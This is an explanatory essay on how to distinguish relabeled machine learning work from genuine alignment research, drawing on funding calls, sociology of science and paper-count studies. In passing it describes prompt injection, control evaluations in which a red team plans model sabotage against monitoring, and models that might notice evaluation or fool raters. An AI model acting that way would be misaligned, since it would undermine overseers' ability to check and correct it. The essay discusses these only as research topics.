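# Telling relabeled machine learning research from new alignment research

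## What relabeling is and what counts as a real change

Relabeling means describing research in the terms of a new field or funder while its questions, methods and evidence stay the same. This became an issue in machine learning once funders began to pay for work on AI safety. Much of that money goes to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Several areas of machine learning research have similar goals and are older than most of this funding. Robustness research studies how well a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or come from an attacker. Fairness research studies unequal treatment or error rates between groups of people. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model computes and why it gives an output. Some of the people who work in these areas now call their work alignment research.

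Someone outside the field who reads that description, such as a grant officer or a student choosing a supervisor, would want to know whether the research changed or only the words used to describe it. This is often hard to tell, partly because alignment researchers disagree about what "alignment" covers.

### The funding calls

Two calls for proposals from 2025 give an idea of what applicants were responding to. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran one of them. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It marked eight areas as favorites and three as areas where it would set a high bar: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems. It wanted applications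 from experts and from people who had barely thought about the topics. It also told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motivations, chiefly the worry that AI systems could develop goals nobody gave them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the other call, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one application in thirteen.

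AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their budgets, plans and "theory of change", meaning the account of how the research would lead to safer systems. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set aside four weeks for this, gave each applicant a "Research Sponsor", and left the final assessment to a panel independent of the sponsors. So the passages that tie a winning proposal to alignment are partly the product of coaching. The coaching may well have changed the experiments too, but a reader who has only the final proposal can't tell whether it did.

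The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published on 20 February 2026, promised a second round, which AISI expected to open that summer. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to run other academic grants.

Coefficient Giving has moved toward very large grants. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $160 million grant to Resolution as its largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. More open calls may follow, since *Coefficient Giving*, an undated fellowship listing from MATS (a training program for AI safety researchers), includes writing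 part of "a future RFP" among a fellow's tasks. Relabeling is mostly a problem in open calls, where applicants arrive with an existing line of work, because an organization founded to do alignment research has little to relabel.

### Framing and technical content

The framing of a paper or proposal is its account of why the work matters and which problem it addresses. It usually appears in the title, the opening of the abstract, the introduction and the closing discussion. The technical content is the question the researchers test, their methods (including the data and models), and the evidence they count as success.

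It helps to consider a project's question, method and accepted evidence separately, because any one of them can change without the others. One Alignment Project grant went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who work on mechanism design, the mathematics of rules and incentives. According to AISI, the team will model how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences, and what changes when designers let the system remember or make it forget. These economists already used this method, but the question is at least partly new, because designers can control what an AI system remembers and can't do the same with a human employee.

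The grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford is harder to classify. They work with an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Silverstein helped develop this one, which should make the outcome of training more predictable. They plan to test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance, a question that would interest anyone who builds optimizers. They also plan to test whether the added predictability lets them steer training toward aligned solutions. How much the content has changed depends on how much of the work goes into steering.

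Accepted evidence is the easiest of the three to overlook. "Unlearning" research tries to remove particular facts from a trained model, such as facts about dangerous viruses. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) restricted the word to methods that pass a severe test. A team of attackers gets the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and some of the deleted facts, and tries by any means to recover the others. If the attackers succeed, the model still contained the facts. Existing methods, according to the guide, "utterly fail" to remove the information. A lab that checks only whether the model still answers questions about viruses may use the same word and similar techniques, but it accepts quite different evidence of success.

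### Four combinations

Framing and content can each change or stay put, which gives four cases.

| | Content unchanged | Content changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing unchanged** | Continuation: a group keeps improving image classifiers | Silent change: "adversarial attacks" move from images to language models |
| **Framing changed** | Relabeling: tests that profile authors become tests of whether models could evade evaluation | Redirection: work on prompt injection becomes work on control evaluations |

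Research in any field usually continues earlier work. In *Defining alignment research*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2024) calls work that improves models in fairly narrow domains "applications research". He thinks most ML research is of this kind and is neither alignment research nor capabilities research, which is usually treated as the opposite of alignment.

Anyone who looks for change by searching for the word "alignment" will miss silent change, where the research changes but its name does not. As Ngo observes, "adversarial attack" used to mean an image altered so that a model would misclassify it. It now also means a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its developer's instructions. A group that followed this shift uses new models and data and measures failure in a new way, but still describes its work by the old name.

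An example of relabeling comes from a guide by the funder Open Philanthropy. The guide listed tests of whether language models can infer facts about an unnamed writer from a writing sample. It counted these as relevant prior work because a model that can read such clues might also notice that it is being evaluated and adjust its behavior. The guide also invited proposals to extend the listed tests. If a group that had run author-profiling tests for privacy research now ran a larger one and added a new introduction about deceptive models, it would be relabeling its work at the funder's suggestion.

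A security group that redirects its work from prompt injection to control evaluations changes its criterion for success. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, and security researchers try to stop the model from obeying them. In a control evaluation, researchers assume that the model itself may be working against its developer. A red team decides how the model will attempt sabotage, and a blue team builds the monitoring around it. The guide notes that the two have much in common, but in a control evaluation the red team typically has to complete an act of sabotage before anyone catches it, which makes the defender's job much easier than blocking every injected instruction.

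Funders can ask researchers to change the research itself or how they describe it, and Open Philanthropy asked for both in one document. It required jailbreak proposals to study cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, and it excluded mere mistakes and hallucinations. For research on whether models can hide dangerous behavior, applicants had to describe how their experiment relates to the concern to be eligible, which they could do in a well-written paragraph without changing the experiment.

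Real cases are rarely as clear as those in the table. OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The essay *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, whose author worked at OpenAI at the time, calls the project unpromising because it stayed stuck in standard ML concepts. A commenter recalled that the project deliberately put an alignment problem into ML terms so that ML researchers could contribute. If so, it seems wrong to call it relabeling, whatever its merits. The project used ML methods, but its question, what a weak supervisor can get out of a stronger system, came from alignment.

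The same essay suggests that renaming an idea can change the research question, for better or worse. "Goal misgeneralization" is an ML-style name for an older alignment worry, that a system trained toward one goal may end up pursuing another. The author thinks the new name damaged the idea by implying that there is a correct way to generalize which the system misses, when the original difficulty was that "correct" has no clear definition here. The author is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", another alignment idea with an ML-style name, because that phrasing seems to have helped people run useful experiments.

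### Why relabeling need not be dishonest

Critics sometimes use the term "safetywashing" for presenting work as a contribution to safety when it is not, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Relabeling is broader and more neutral, and it has several innocent causes.

Old work can turn out to be relevant to a new problem, as author profiling did. Ngo points to Darwin, whose studies of barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life, and expects discoveries about neural networks to generalize in the same way. Funders count on this. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by discipline and invites proposals from anyone whose work seems relevant to the program's goals, so a mathematician who points out such a connection is doing what the institute asked.

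A project can also enter or leave the field without changing, because the field's boundary can move. Open Philanthropy said that its list of 21 areas leaned toward topics its evaluators already knew, and that its priorities would probably change.

The word "alignment", which first referred to a problem about the goals of future AI systems, now also covers the routine training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite. In that training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. Commenters on Ngo's post tried to work out when companies started to call such models "aligned". Ngo had at first put some of the blame for this on the alignment community. One commenter objected that the habit came from OpenAI around the release of ChatGPT, and recalled complaining about it at the time.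 Others pointed to earlier examples in a 2022 paper on Anthropic's early assistant, OpenAI's announcement of its InstructGPT models in January 2022, and OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code. Ngo then removed the passage that blamed the alignment community.

Researchers first presented RLHF as an alignment strategy, according to the forum post *Alignment and capabilities*, so companies did not simply borrow the word. The post's author has the "loose impression" that RLHF went on to make models considerably more capable. It became standard practice and kept its old label. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was using "alignment" both for this standard training and for research into its problems. Its guide describes human ratings as a core component of "modern-day LLM alignment training" (an LLM is a large language model) and, in the same passage, requests research on how models learn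 to fool the raters. So a paper about preference training that is described as alignment research may not have been relabeled.

### Usefulness, and what the grant caused

Whether someone relabeled a project is a separate question from whether the project is any good. Work can be valuable even if only its name changed, and switching to entirely new questions doesn't guarantee that a researcher will learn anything. Usefulness is also much harder to judge than relabeling because, according to Ngo, the effects of research are difficult to foresee and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended it. Comparing someone's experiments before and after a grant can show whether the experiments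 changed, but it won't settle that disagreement.

Whether research has really changed is a separate question from what the grant caused. AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, an earlier program that made awards of up to £200,000 for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Relabeled work can meet that condition. If a lab is about to drop a line of research for lack of money, describes it in new terms and wins a grant, the research continues because of the grant but hasn't changed. A researcher can also turn to alignment before applying, in which case the change is real but the grant didn't cause it.

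### Aim or content

The definitions above are based on the content of the research. Not everyone in the field would accept that. If aims determine whether work counts as alignment research, a new label can be a real change by itself.

Ngo argues for judging the research. In his view, "alignment" and "capabilities" are properties of AI systems, and applying the terms to kinds of research causes trouble because so much work serves both. Since people will keep using the terms this way, he offers two tests. The first is how far the work concerns a model's worst behavior, which may be rare and may appear only when the model expects no one to notice, rather than its average performance. The second is how far the work tries to understand the model's internal reasoning rather than describe or improve its behavior. Research falls on a spectrum, with alignment research scoring high on both tests. He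 puts adversarial robustness on the engineering side because the best available defenses are patches with little principle behind them. A robustness lab would therefore have to do different experiments to move toward the alignment end of his spectrum.

One commenter preferred a simpler rule, that alignment research is research whose main goal is to work out how to make AI systems aligned. On this view, the important change is in researchers' goals. Someone who wants to understand neural networks out of curiosity is doing basic science, but becomes an alignment researcher if the aim is to predict, say, how a future system would behave if it had a real chance to seize power. The commenter also thought motives were easier to judge than long-run effects, because people usually state their motives.

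Ngo replied that the rule was too broad and not informative enough. A team that trains a frontier model so that it can study the model's alignment would qualify. And a reader could go through everything by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability whom Ngo credits with doing more for alignment than almost anyone, and still not know whether it was alignment research, since nobody can measure how much of Olah's motivation is curiosity. Ngo also worried that under a rule about aims, grants would go to people who use the right phrases. The commenter largely conceded the point about grants, agreeing that funders should instead ask whether the proposed research looks useful for alignment.

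The thread's participants did not end up agreeing about content either. People can read the same papers and judge their relevance to alignment very differently. One participant called Olah's work roughly irrelevant to alignment and attributed this to motivation. A later respondent accepted Ngo's general direction but wanted two more axes, and doubted that understanding deep learning (today's dominant kind of ML) deserved so much emphasis.

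The content view is the safer starting point for an outsider, because a funding call gives people a reason to revise their stated aims. AISI defined the scope of the Alignment Project largely by aim, as two challenges that a project should address, and an applicant can fit a scope like that by explaining an existing project differently. But the aim view can't be dismissed, since a sincere change of aim ought to affect the research. After coming to worry about systems that seize power, the commenter's curious scientist would presumably start testing how models behave when they have an opportunity to do it. That work may take a year or two to appear in print, and until then a scientist whose aim has sincerely changed and one who has only relabeled old work could have published the same paper.

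## What researchers say about fitting their work to a label

One way to tell those two scientists apart is to ask them what they did. Social scientists were asking physicists, health researchers and nanotechnologists this kind of question before there was much money for AI safety. Many answered candidly, but people seem better at explaining why scientists relabel their work than at judging whether they have done it themselves.

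### Adapting to funders

In *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) used interviews with 45 experimental physicists in Germany and 21 in Australia to compare how they coped when shrinking university budgets made them depend on outside money. Their strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to suit them differed between the two countries, and between top scientists and everyone else. Laudel concluded that this adaptation affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was.

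A researcher who finds a funder that already wants the work has no need to relabel it. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, counts Laudel's study among those that treat researchers as knowing how to deal with funders, whereas earlier research had stressed the funders' power. Laudel's later review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023), describes adapting the content of research as only one of four kinds of response. Researchers also try to change the funding environment, find other resources, or use what they have differently. Laudel thinks all four end up affecting the research.

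Laudel expects the 2006 findings to hold in other fields that need expensive resources and have moved from regular university budgets to external grants. Machine learning only partly fits this description. Experiments on large models are expensive, but many ML researchers can also get money and computing from companies, so a safety funder probably has less power over them than a physics funder has over a physicist with no other source of funding.

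Scientists can also keep their research the same and change what they call it. Jane Calvert studied how people use the term "basic research", which roughly means research with no practical application in view. In *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice* (2004), Calvert found six definitions in use among British and American scientists and policy makers. A later paper by Calvert drew on interviews with 49 such people. Interviewees often defined the term one way and then used it in another, according to the University of Warwick's summary of that paper, *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006).

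Calvert found that scientists use this looseness to make their work look more applied when that helps, or to protect themselves from evaluation by calling it basic. Not all of this is evasive. One interviewee used the word "basic" early in conversations with companies so that nobody would expect a patent during the grant.

Officials also relabel research. They reclassified nuclear fusion research from applied to basic because a power station was still a long way off, and one official told Calvert that this could put off awkward questions about progress. Fusion scientists had made a similar move. *When Big Science Fails To Deliver, Researchers Invent New Strategies*, by Anderson, recounts that when falling oil prices threatened funding for alternative energy in the early 1980s, Harold Furth, the head of Princeton's plasma laboratory, began to promote his program as good basic research instead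 of the pursuit of a working reactor. The new description didn't require him to change his experiments.

Interviewers spoke to 41 health researchers in New Zealand who led projects funded by the country's Health Research Council, 29 of them experienced grant holders. The researchers said an application had to show that the research was feasible, that it fitted the council's priorities and that the team had a good record.

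Some researchers changed their research to fit the priorities. One moved a whole program from basic toward applied work after "subtle and not so subtle hints". Another said that the team "did the study that their criteria wanted" and might have chosen a different one if left alone. The same person described this as "deliberately massaging our grant". Without the rest of the answer, a reader would probably take that phrase as an admission of relabeling, but the team had run a different study.

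To show feasibility, applicants had to supply so much preliminary data that some had almost finished the study before they applied. This could help someone reading an alignment proposal, because preliminary results on a new question are evidence that the work has already begun to change, unlike results from the old project with a new introduction, which are evidence that it hasn't.

How well a proposal predicts the later research depends on the funder. One interviewee recalled a time when scientists could win a grant for one set of aims and never address them, without trouble, as long as they kept publishing. This person felt that, by the time of the interviews, funders held scientists to their original plans. The names on a proposal are a less reliable guide. Several interviewees described putting a senior scientist at the front for status while someone junior did most of the work, so a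 well-known alignment researcher named on a proposal may have had little influence on the experiments.

### Who owned "nanotechnology"

Nanotechnology is probably the closest precedent for what is happening to alignment. A lot of money came with the new label, which people in older fields could plausibly claim. "Nano" refers to billionths of a meter, and many chemists, physicists and materials scientists already worked at that scale. According to the historian W. Patrick McCray, US federal agencies were giving out almost a billion dollars a year for nanotechnology research in 2004.

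Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized nanotechnology, used the word to mean tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. He traced this vision to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. In *Nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler complained that the word had come to cover any technology with nanoscale features, which let specialists from many fields attach "unrelated research" to Feynman's prestige. In his account, leaders of the resulting funding coalition then tried to define the field to exclude the original vision.

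Drexler's followers tell a stronger version. They believe that his vision inspired the US government's nanotechnology program and that chemists and materials scientists then hijacked it, as the nanoscientist Richard Jones relates in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Drexler himself could be milder. When a blogger asked him in October 2003 whether Intel's newest chips were really nanotechnology, he thought they qualified. He said he only wanted people to understand that the term had a new use, according to *Intel's 'Nano Inside'* (2003).

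The history of the word doesn't clearly favor Drexler either. Norio Taniguchi coined "nano-technology" in 1974 for work on thin films, which is much closer to what materials scientists do than to atom-by-atom machines. Jones also cites research suggesting that people considered Feynman's lecture important only in retrospect. We can't determine whether a particular lab changed its work when it adopted a word by looking at who used the word first or most ambitiously.

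Outsiders made the accusation too. Gordon Wozniak, a scientist on the Berkeley city council, called nanoscience "existing science that's been hyped" to get federal money. He was trying to calm fears about a new laboratory, so it suited him to say nothing new was going on. The blogger replied in *Nano not hep to this cat* (2003) that the researchers there planned real nanoscience, and that one of them, Steven Louie, had just won a nanotechnology prize. But the prize shows only that people in the field admired Louie's work, which they could have done even if the work hadn't changed.

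### What would happen if the money vanished

Social scientists at Lancaster University once asked Jones whether nanoscientists would simply go back to being chemists and physicists if nanotechnology went out of fashion and grant applications began to fail because they used the word "nano".

In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, Jones says his first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists are cynical about funding and would relabel their work again. On reflection he thought two changes would last. Nanoscientists had become used to working across disciplines, which was rare in universities twenty years earlier. They had also moved from testing theories and characterizing materials to building "widgets or gizmos" that did something, even if they were far from being products. Jones thought this had changed how scientists judged each other's work and what the leading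 journals published.

If Jones is right about the gizmos, scientists across a whole field had changed what they accepted as evidence of success. He says the shift coincided with nanotechnology funding but doesn't claim that the funding caused it. In a reply to a commenter, he also stressed how much of the nanotechnology in the industries he knew best continued older work on colloids and polymers. Jones acknowledges in a later chapter that he was hardly a neutral observer, since he took part in the science, argued for a particular view of it and advised a national funding agency.

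His question would be a good one to ask alignment researchers. Someone who would keep running the same experiments under another name if safety funding disappeared has probably relabeled their work. The answer is only a prediction, though, and Jones changed his own answer after a little thought.

### Six Irish research teams

Battard (2014), in *Policy Makers' Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline*, compared what scientists said about the nanotechnology label with what they did. The Irish government began funding nanotechnology in 2001. Battard interviewed members of six research teams, which he named with Greek letters, and reviewed their publications. The table gives the share of each team's papers that had "nano" in the title, abstract or keywords, and the share published in journals that the Web of Science, a citation database, classed as nanotechnology.

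| Team and period | What happened to the work | Papers using "nano" | Papers in "nano" journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 2008–2011 | Two groups combined to study nanoparticles in living systems | 53% | 17% |
| Beta, 2007–2011 | New laboratory, also on nanoparticles and biology | 89% | 38% |
| Gamma, 2006–2011 | Joined a nanotechnology center; same line of computational physics | 25% | 15% |
| Delta, 1999–2011 | Same line of materials science | 36% | 8% |
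| Epsilon, 1999–2011 | Same line of surface science | 5% | 17% |
| Omega, 1999–2011 | Same line of surface science | 9% | 13% |

Alpha and Beta changed their work. Both belonged to a consortium that paid for nanotechnology equipment and staff, and scientists from different disciplines came to share instruments and projects. Alpha originally planned to keep research on the properties of nanoparticles separate from research on their toxicity, but its students and postdoctoral researchers ended up working on both.

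Gamma and Delta probably relabeled their research. Both teams adopted the label fairly late in their leaders' careers, and Battard found no change in the direction of their work. Gamma simulates the behavior of atoms, which has many uses. It could adapt its work to solar energy, for example, to suit a funding call from Saudi Arabia. Its method would stay the same, though it is debatable whether the question would be new or an old one with a new application.

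Epsilon and Omega worked at the same scale but didn't use the label. Epsilon's leader told Battard, "I don't care if people do not think I am a nanotechnologist", although the team studied thin films, for which Taniguchi had coined the word "nanotechnology". Both teams still received publicly funded equipment and salaries through broader programs that also supported nanotechnology.

The interviews were a poor guide to which teams had changed their research. Alpha's leader had long suspected that nanotechnology was a bandwagon, a buzzword and a way to get grants, and had only recently come to think there was more to it, yet the team's research did change. A doctoral student at Delta said, "I generally don't try to sell my work as nanotechnology", but more than a third of the team's papers used the word. The student may have been sincere, since other people wrote many of those papers.

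The two counts in the table also rank the teams differently. Delta used the word far more often than Epsilon, but Epsilon published twice as large a share of its papers in nanotechnology journals, and neither team had changed its research direction.

Battard's explanation is that funders can change buildings and equipment fairly quickly, but have much less effect on how scientists think and whom they regard as their peers. Even Alpha and Beta sometimes had to split a project to suit the journals of older disciplines. This explanation may not fully apply to machine learning, where a researcher can often turn to a new question without a new laboratory. An ML group therefore has less excuse for continuing its old experiments than a physics group with an expensive microscope.

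### Safetywashing

Most of what people in AI safety have said about relabeling comes from arguments on forums that aren't designed to keep people anonymous, and many of the participants have a stake. A 2022 forum post proposed the word "safetywashing" by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. Its author expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. Naming the practice would make it easier to notice and therefore to avoid.

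The post's main example was a new company that planned to train AI systems to use every API (an interface that lets one program use another) in the world. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As the author understood the argument, the project would help with alignment by collecting feedback about what people want. The author guessed that it would do more harm than good, but said they knew nothing about it beyond the company's website.

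One commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018. The term has since spread, and a later paper on safety benchmarks used it in its title.

The author thinks greenwashing can be sincere. Some hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels do care about water, and the signs probably do a little good. One commenter described leaving a well-paid job to become a trainee in AI policy at the European Parliament, and later concluding that the real goal had been to do something that *looked* like contributing to AI safety. The trainee's explanation of how the work would lead to safe AI had always been strained, but the trainee would presumably have given it in good faith if asked at the time.

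### X-Risk Sheets

One remedy proposed in the discussion under the post was the X-Risk Sheet, a form that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a colleague had introduced. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers who claim that a paper reduces such risks from AI would attach a completed sheet to explain how the paper does so and give evidence that it doesn't merely make AI systems more capable.

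A critic replied that the idea reminded them of the safety questionnaires that psychology students had to complete before running a study. Most students did what they had already planned, then adjusted their answers to fit just before the deadline. The critic cited the sheet attached to a recent forecasting paper, which said that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might cause. The critic thought researchers could use an argument that abstract to claim that nearly any AI paper reduces existential risk. If sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, and there would be more safetywashing.

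Someone who worked for Hendrycks, in remarks he had not reviewed, agreed that people would exploit the sheet but thought that they exploit conversation and vagueness much more. The defender argued that a written answer stays the same for every audience, and that researchers whose paper is mostly about capabilities would have to admit it or commit themselves to a contorted argument that others could attack. The defender added that without the sheet, the forecasting researchers would still have told funders that their paper was relevant to safety, and the critic would have had no text to find unconvincing.

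The defender seems right about that last point. But the critic could dismiss the forecasting argument partly because they had spent two years building a platform for AI forecasts and had come to think that work didn't matter for alignment. A grant officer without that experience might find the same paragraph persuasive. The sheet gives experts something to criticize, so it helps an outsider only if an expert does so. The defender accepted this, and said that no form could help a funder who only checked whether the boxes were ticked.

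The two also disagreed about who would fill in the sheets. The defender would have worried if every conference required one, but saw little danger in requiring them for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding, since those researchers already talk about safety. That seems too optimistic about funding. If a grant depended on the sheet, a group with an established robustness program and no interest in existential risk would have a new reason to write about existential risk.

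### Who else has a claim to the word "safety"

A separate forum post listed ways a company might safetywash, such as talking about safety while meaning other things the public wants from AI, like a lack of bias or hatefulness. A commenter objected that this work is relevant to safety, because anyone who wants future systems to be harmless should presumably learn to make present ones harmless. The commenter also argued that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so accusations of safetywashing could be used to attack anyone who favors a different approach.

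The post's author didn't want to give people something to attack others with, but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare was as well known as the commenter implied. The author proposed separating researchers by motive. Some work on sexist outputs as practice for preventing a catastrophe, and others think sexism in AI systems is important in its own right. A third group finds the catastrophic risks too hard and turns to bias because they know how to make progress on it. The author expected the trouble to come from this third group if they called their work "safety". The commenter then described another kind of researcher, who takes misaligned AI seriously, finds the arguments for extinction risk flimsy, and works on the harms of existing systems. It would be strange to tell this person not to call the work AI safety.

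Sorting people by motive has the same weakness Ngo saw in judging research by its aims, because motives are hard to infer from a paper. The researcher the commenter described hasn't relabeled anything, because they meant present harms by "safety" from the start. Several people in these discussions preferred "existential safety" for the narrower concern. A more exact term would at least clarify what an author is claiming, although researchers who want the money could adopt it too.

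### Why nobody can say how common it is

Interviews and confessions show that relabeling happens and offer believable reasons for it, but they can't show how common it is. The New Zealand interviewers contacted 110 grant holders, and 41 agreed to talk. This sample excluded researchers who had relabeled a project and won no grant. Participants could also edit their quotations and may have removed some of the more embarrassing ones. People who comment on a post about safetywashing are an even less representative group.

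Battard also looked beyond the six teams. He compiled 1,966 nanotechnology papers published between 1998 and 2006 with at least one author based in Ireland, and studied the careers of the most prolific authors. The established scientists' papers had stayed close to their original disciplines. Younger researchers, some of whom had doctorates in nanotechnology, were more open to crossing between fields. This suggests that the established scientists had mostly continued their earlier work. But the papers came from a database search, so the scientists may never have called them nanotechnology. Estimating how many researchers relabel their work would require tracking what grantees publish before and after they are funded, and comparing them with similar researchers who weren't funded.

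## Counts of safety papers and where the boundary is drawn

Unlike interviews, counts of papers can cover a whole field and don't depend on anyone's candor. Several groups have counted AI safety papers, and all found growth. But each group had to decide which papers were about safety, and that decision changes the total a great deal. The total can also rise because researchers relabel their work.

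### Searching for words

The simplest way to count safety papers is to search a database for terms that safety researchers use. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) did this in *AI safety* for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found strong growth, with interpretability contributing the most.

Their idea of safety was very broad, covering fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability as well as value alignment. The journal with the most technical papers in their collection was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). These are standard techniques, and probably few of the people who used them thought they were working on AI safety. The 90% figure doesn't show whether the definition is too broad, because a paper that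 explains a decision tree is a correct result if explainability counts as safety. It also doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, plus another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after screening. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some training examples are mislabeled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, which included research on existential risk and on agents that resist correction.

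They concluded that AI safety is much wider than existential risk and continues older traditions of safety engineering. That may be right, but a search for "robust" would find a lot of robustness research in any case. Their screening rule is more relevant to relabeling. They excluded a paper if its stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. If two groups built the same noise-resistant classifier and only one mentioned safety, only that group's paper would count.

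Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also noticed a change in research that trains agents in simulation. Most of the earlier studies were motivated by technical problems in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. More recent ones explicitly addressed aligning a system's rewards with human goals. The researchers may have taken up a new question, or they may have done the same kind of work and introduced it differently. The number of papers would be the same either way.

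Keyword searches also pick up many irrelevant papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compiled 114 safety keywords, which included specific terms like "reward hacking" but also general ones like "testing" and "validation". When they tried the keywords on papers they had already labeled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 41% of the other papers. The 91% probably overstates how well the keywords find safety papers, because the safety papers in this test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

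### Starting from a list

Another approach starts with papers that people in the field already accept as alignment research. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) extended existing bibliographies by hand and collected 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They added 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish informally.

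Kirchner and colleagues turned each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. A clustering program then sorted the collection into five groups of similar texts, which they gave names such as "value alignment" and "AI governance". Clustering can show how a collection divides up, but someone must first choose what the collection includes. The choice of five groups was partly subjective, and Kirchner and colleagues warned that papers in the same group don't necessarily share methods or a research agenda. An old project with a new abstract could therefore end up in the same group as real alignment research.

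In one hand-built list of alignment research, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019. The researchers who compiled the list suspected that they had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers those papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier scored the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on the whole AI section of arXiv and kept the papers that scored above 75%, a cutoff they chose partly by inspecting individual papers.

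The classifier selected 4,621 papers, which showed a rise as steep as the one on the forum instead of a decline. The hand-built list was probably incomplete. Still, the same team could have reported that alignment research on arXiv was shrinking or booming, depending on which method it stopped at.

### Asking a language model

Recent counts use language models, which can take context into account. A keyword search can't separate papers on AI alignment from papers that use "alignment" to mean, for example, lining up two medical images.

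Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords to narrow them to fewer than 12,000. A language model then classified these by title and abstract, keeping 6,442 whose main contribution was in safety or ethics. Its instructions defined AI safety as making advanced systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and explicitly included robustness and interpretability. Two people who checked a sample agreed closely with each other and with the model. Their agreement shows that the definition was easy to apply, but not whether robustness research should count as safety.

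In the final step, Roytburg and Miller again relied on vocabulary. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They designed the system to study who writes papers with whom, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. It would be a poor way to detect relabeling, because an author could move a fairness paper from "pure ethics" to "mixed" by adding the phrase "AI safety" to the abstract.

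### A narrower definition of safety

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and tried to keep ordinary reliability research out of the safety count. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether safety research addresses anti-Black racism, and they found that none of the safety papers named Black communities.

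They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one AI companies use in their safety frameworks.

The classification had two stages. In the first, a language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. When unsure, it was supposed to choose safety or ethics so that the second stage could correct any mistakes. This gave 3,172 candidate safety papers. In the second stage, a related model with a longer prompt scored whether safety was a side note, one of several equal goals or the primary goal. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

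Their appendix gives rules for topics that could go in more than one class.

| Topic | Counts as safety | Counts as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks | Attacks on language models and agents | Attacks on narrow vision models (reliability) |
| Interpretability | General insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models | Explanations for people a system affects (ethics); after-the-fact explanations of narrow models (reliability) |
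| Social bias in language models | Papers that treat bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models | Other papers on bias (ethics) |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Training methods that protect privacy (ethics) |

The longer prompt also has worked examples for unlearning. Silva and Oduro planned to release their prompts only after a venue accepted the paper, and none of their 19 safety subfields is specifically for unlearning, so it's unclear which unlearning papers they counted.

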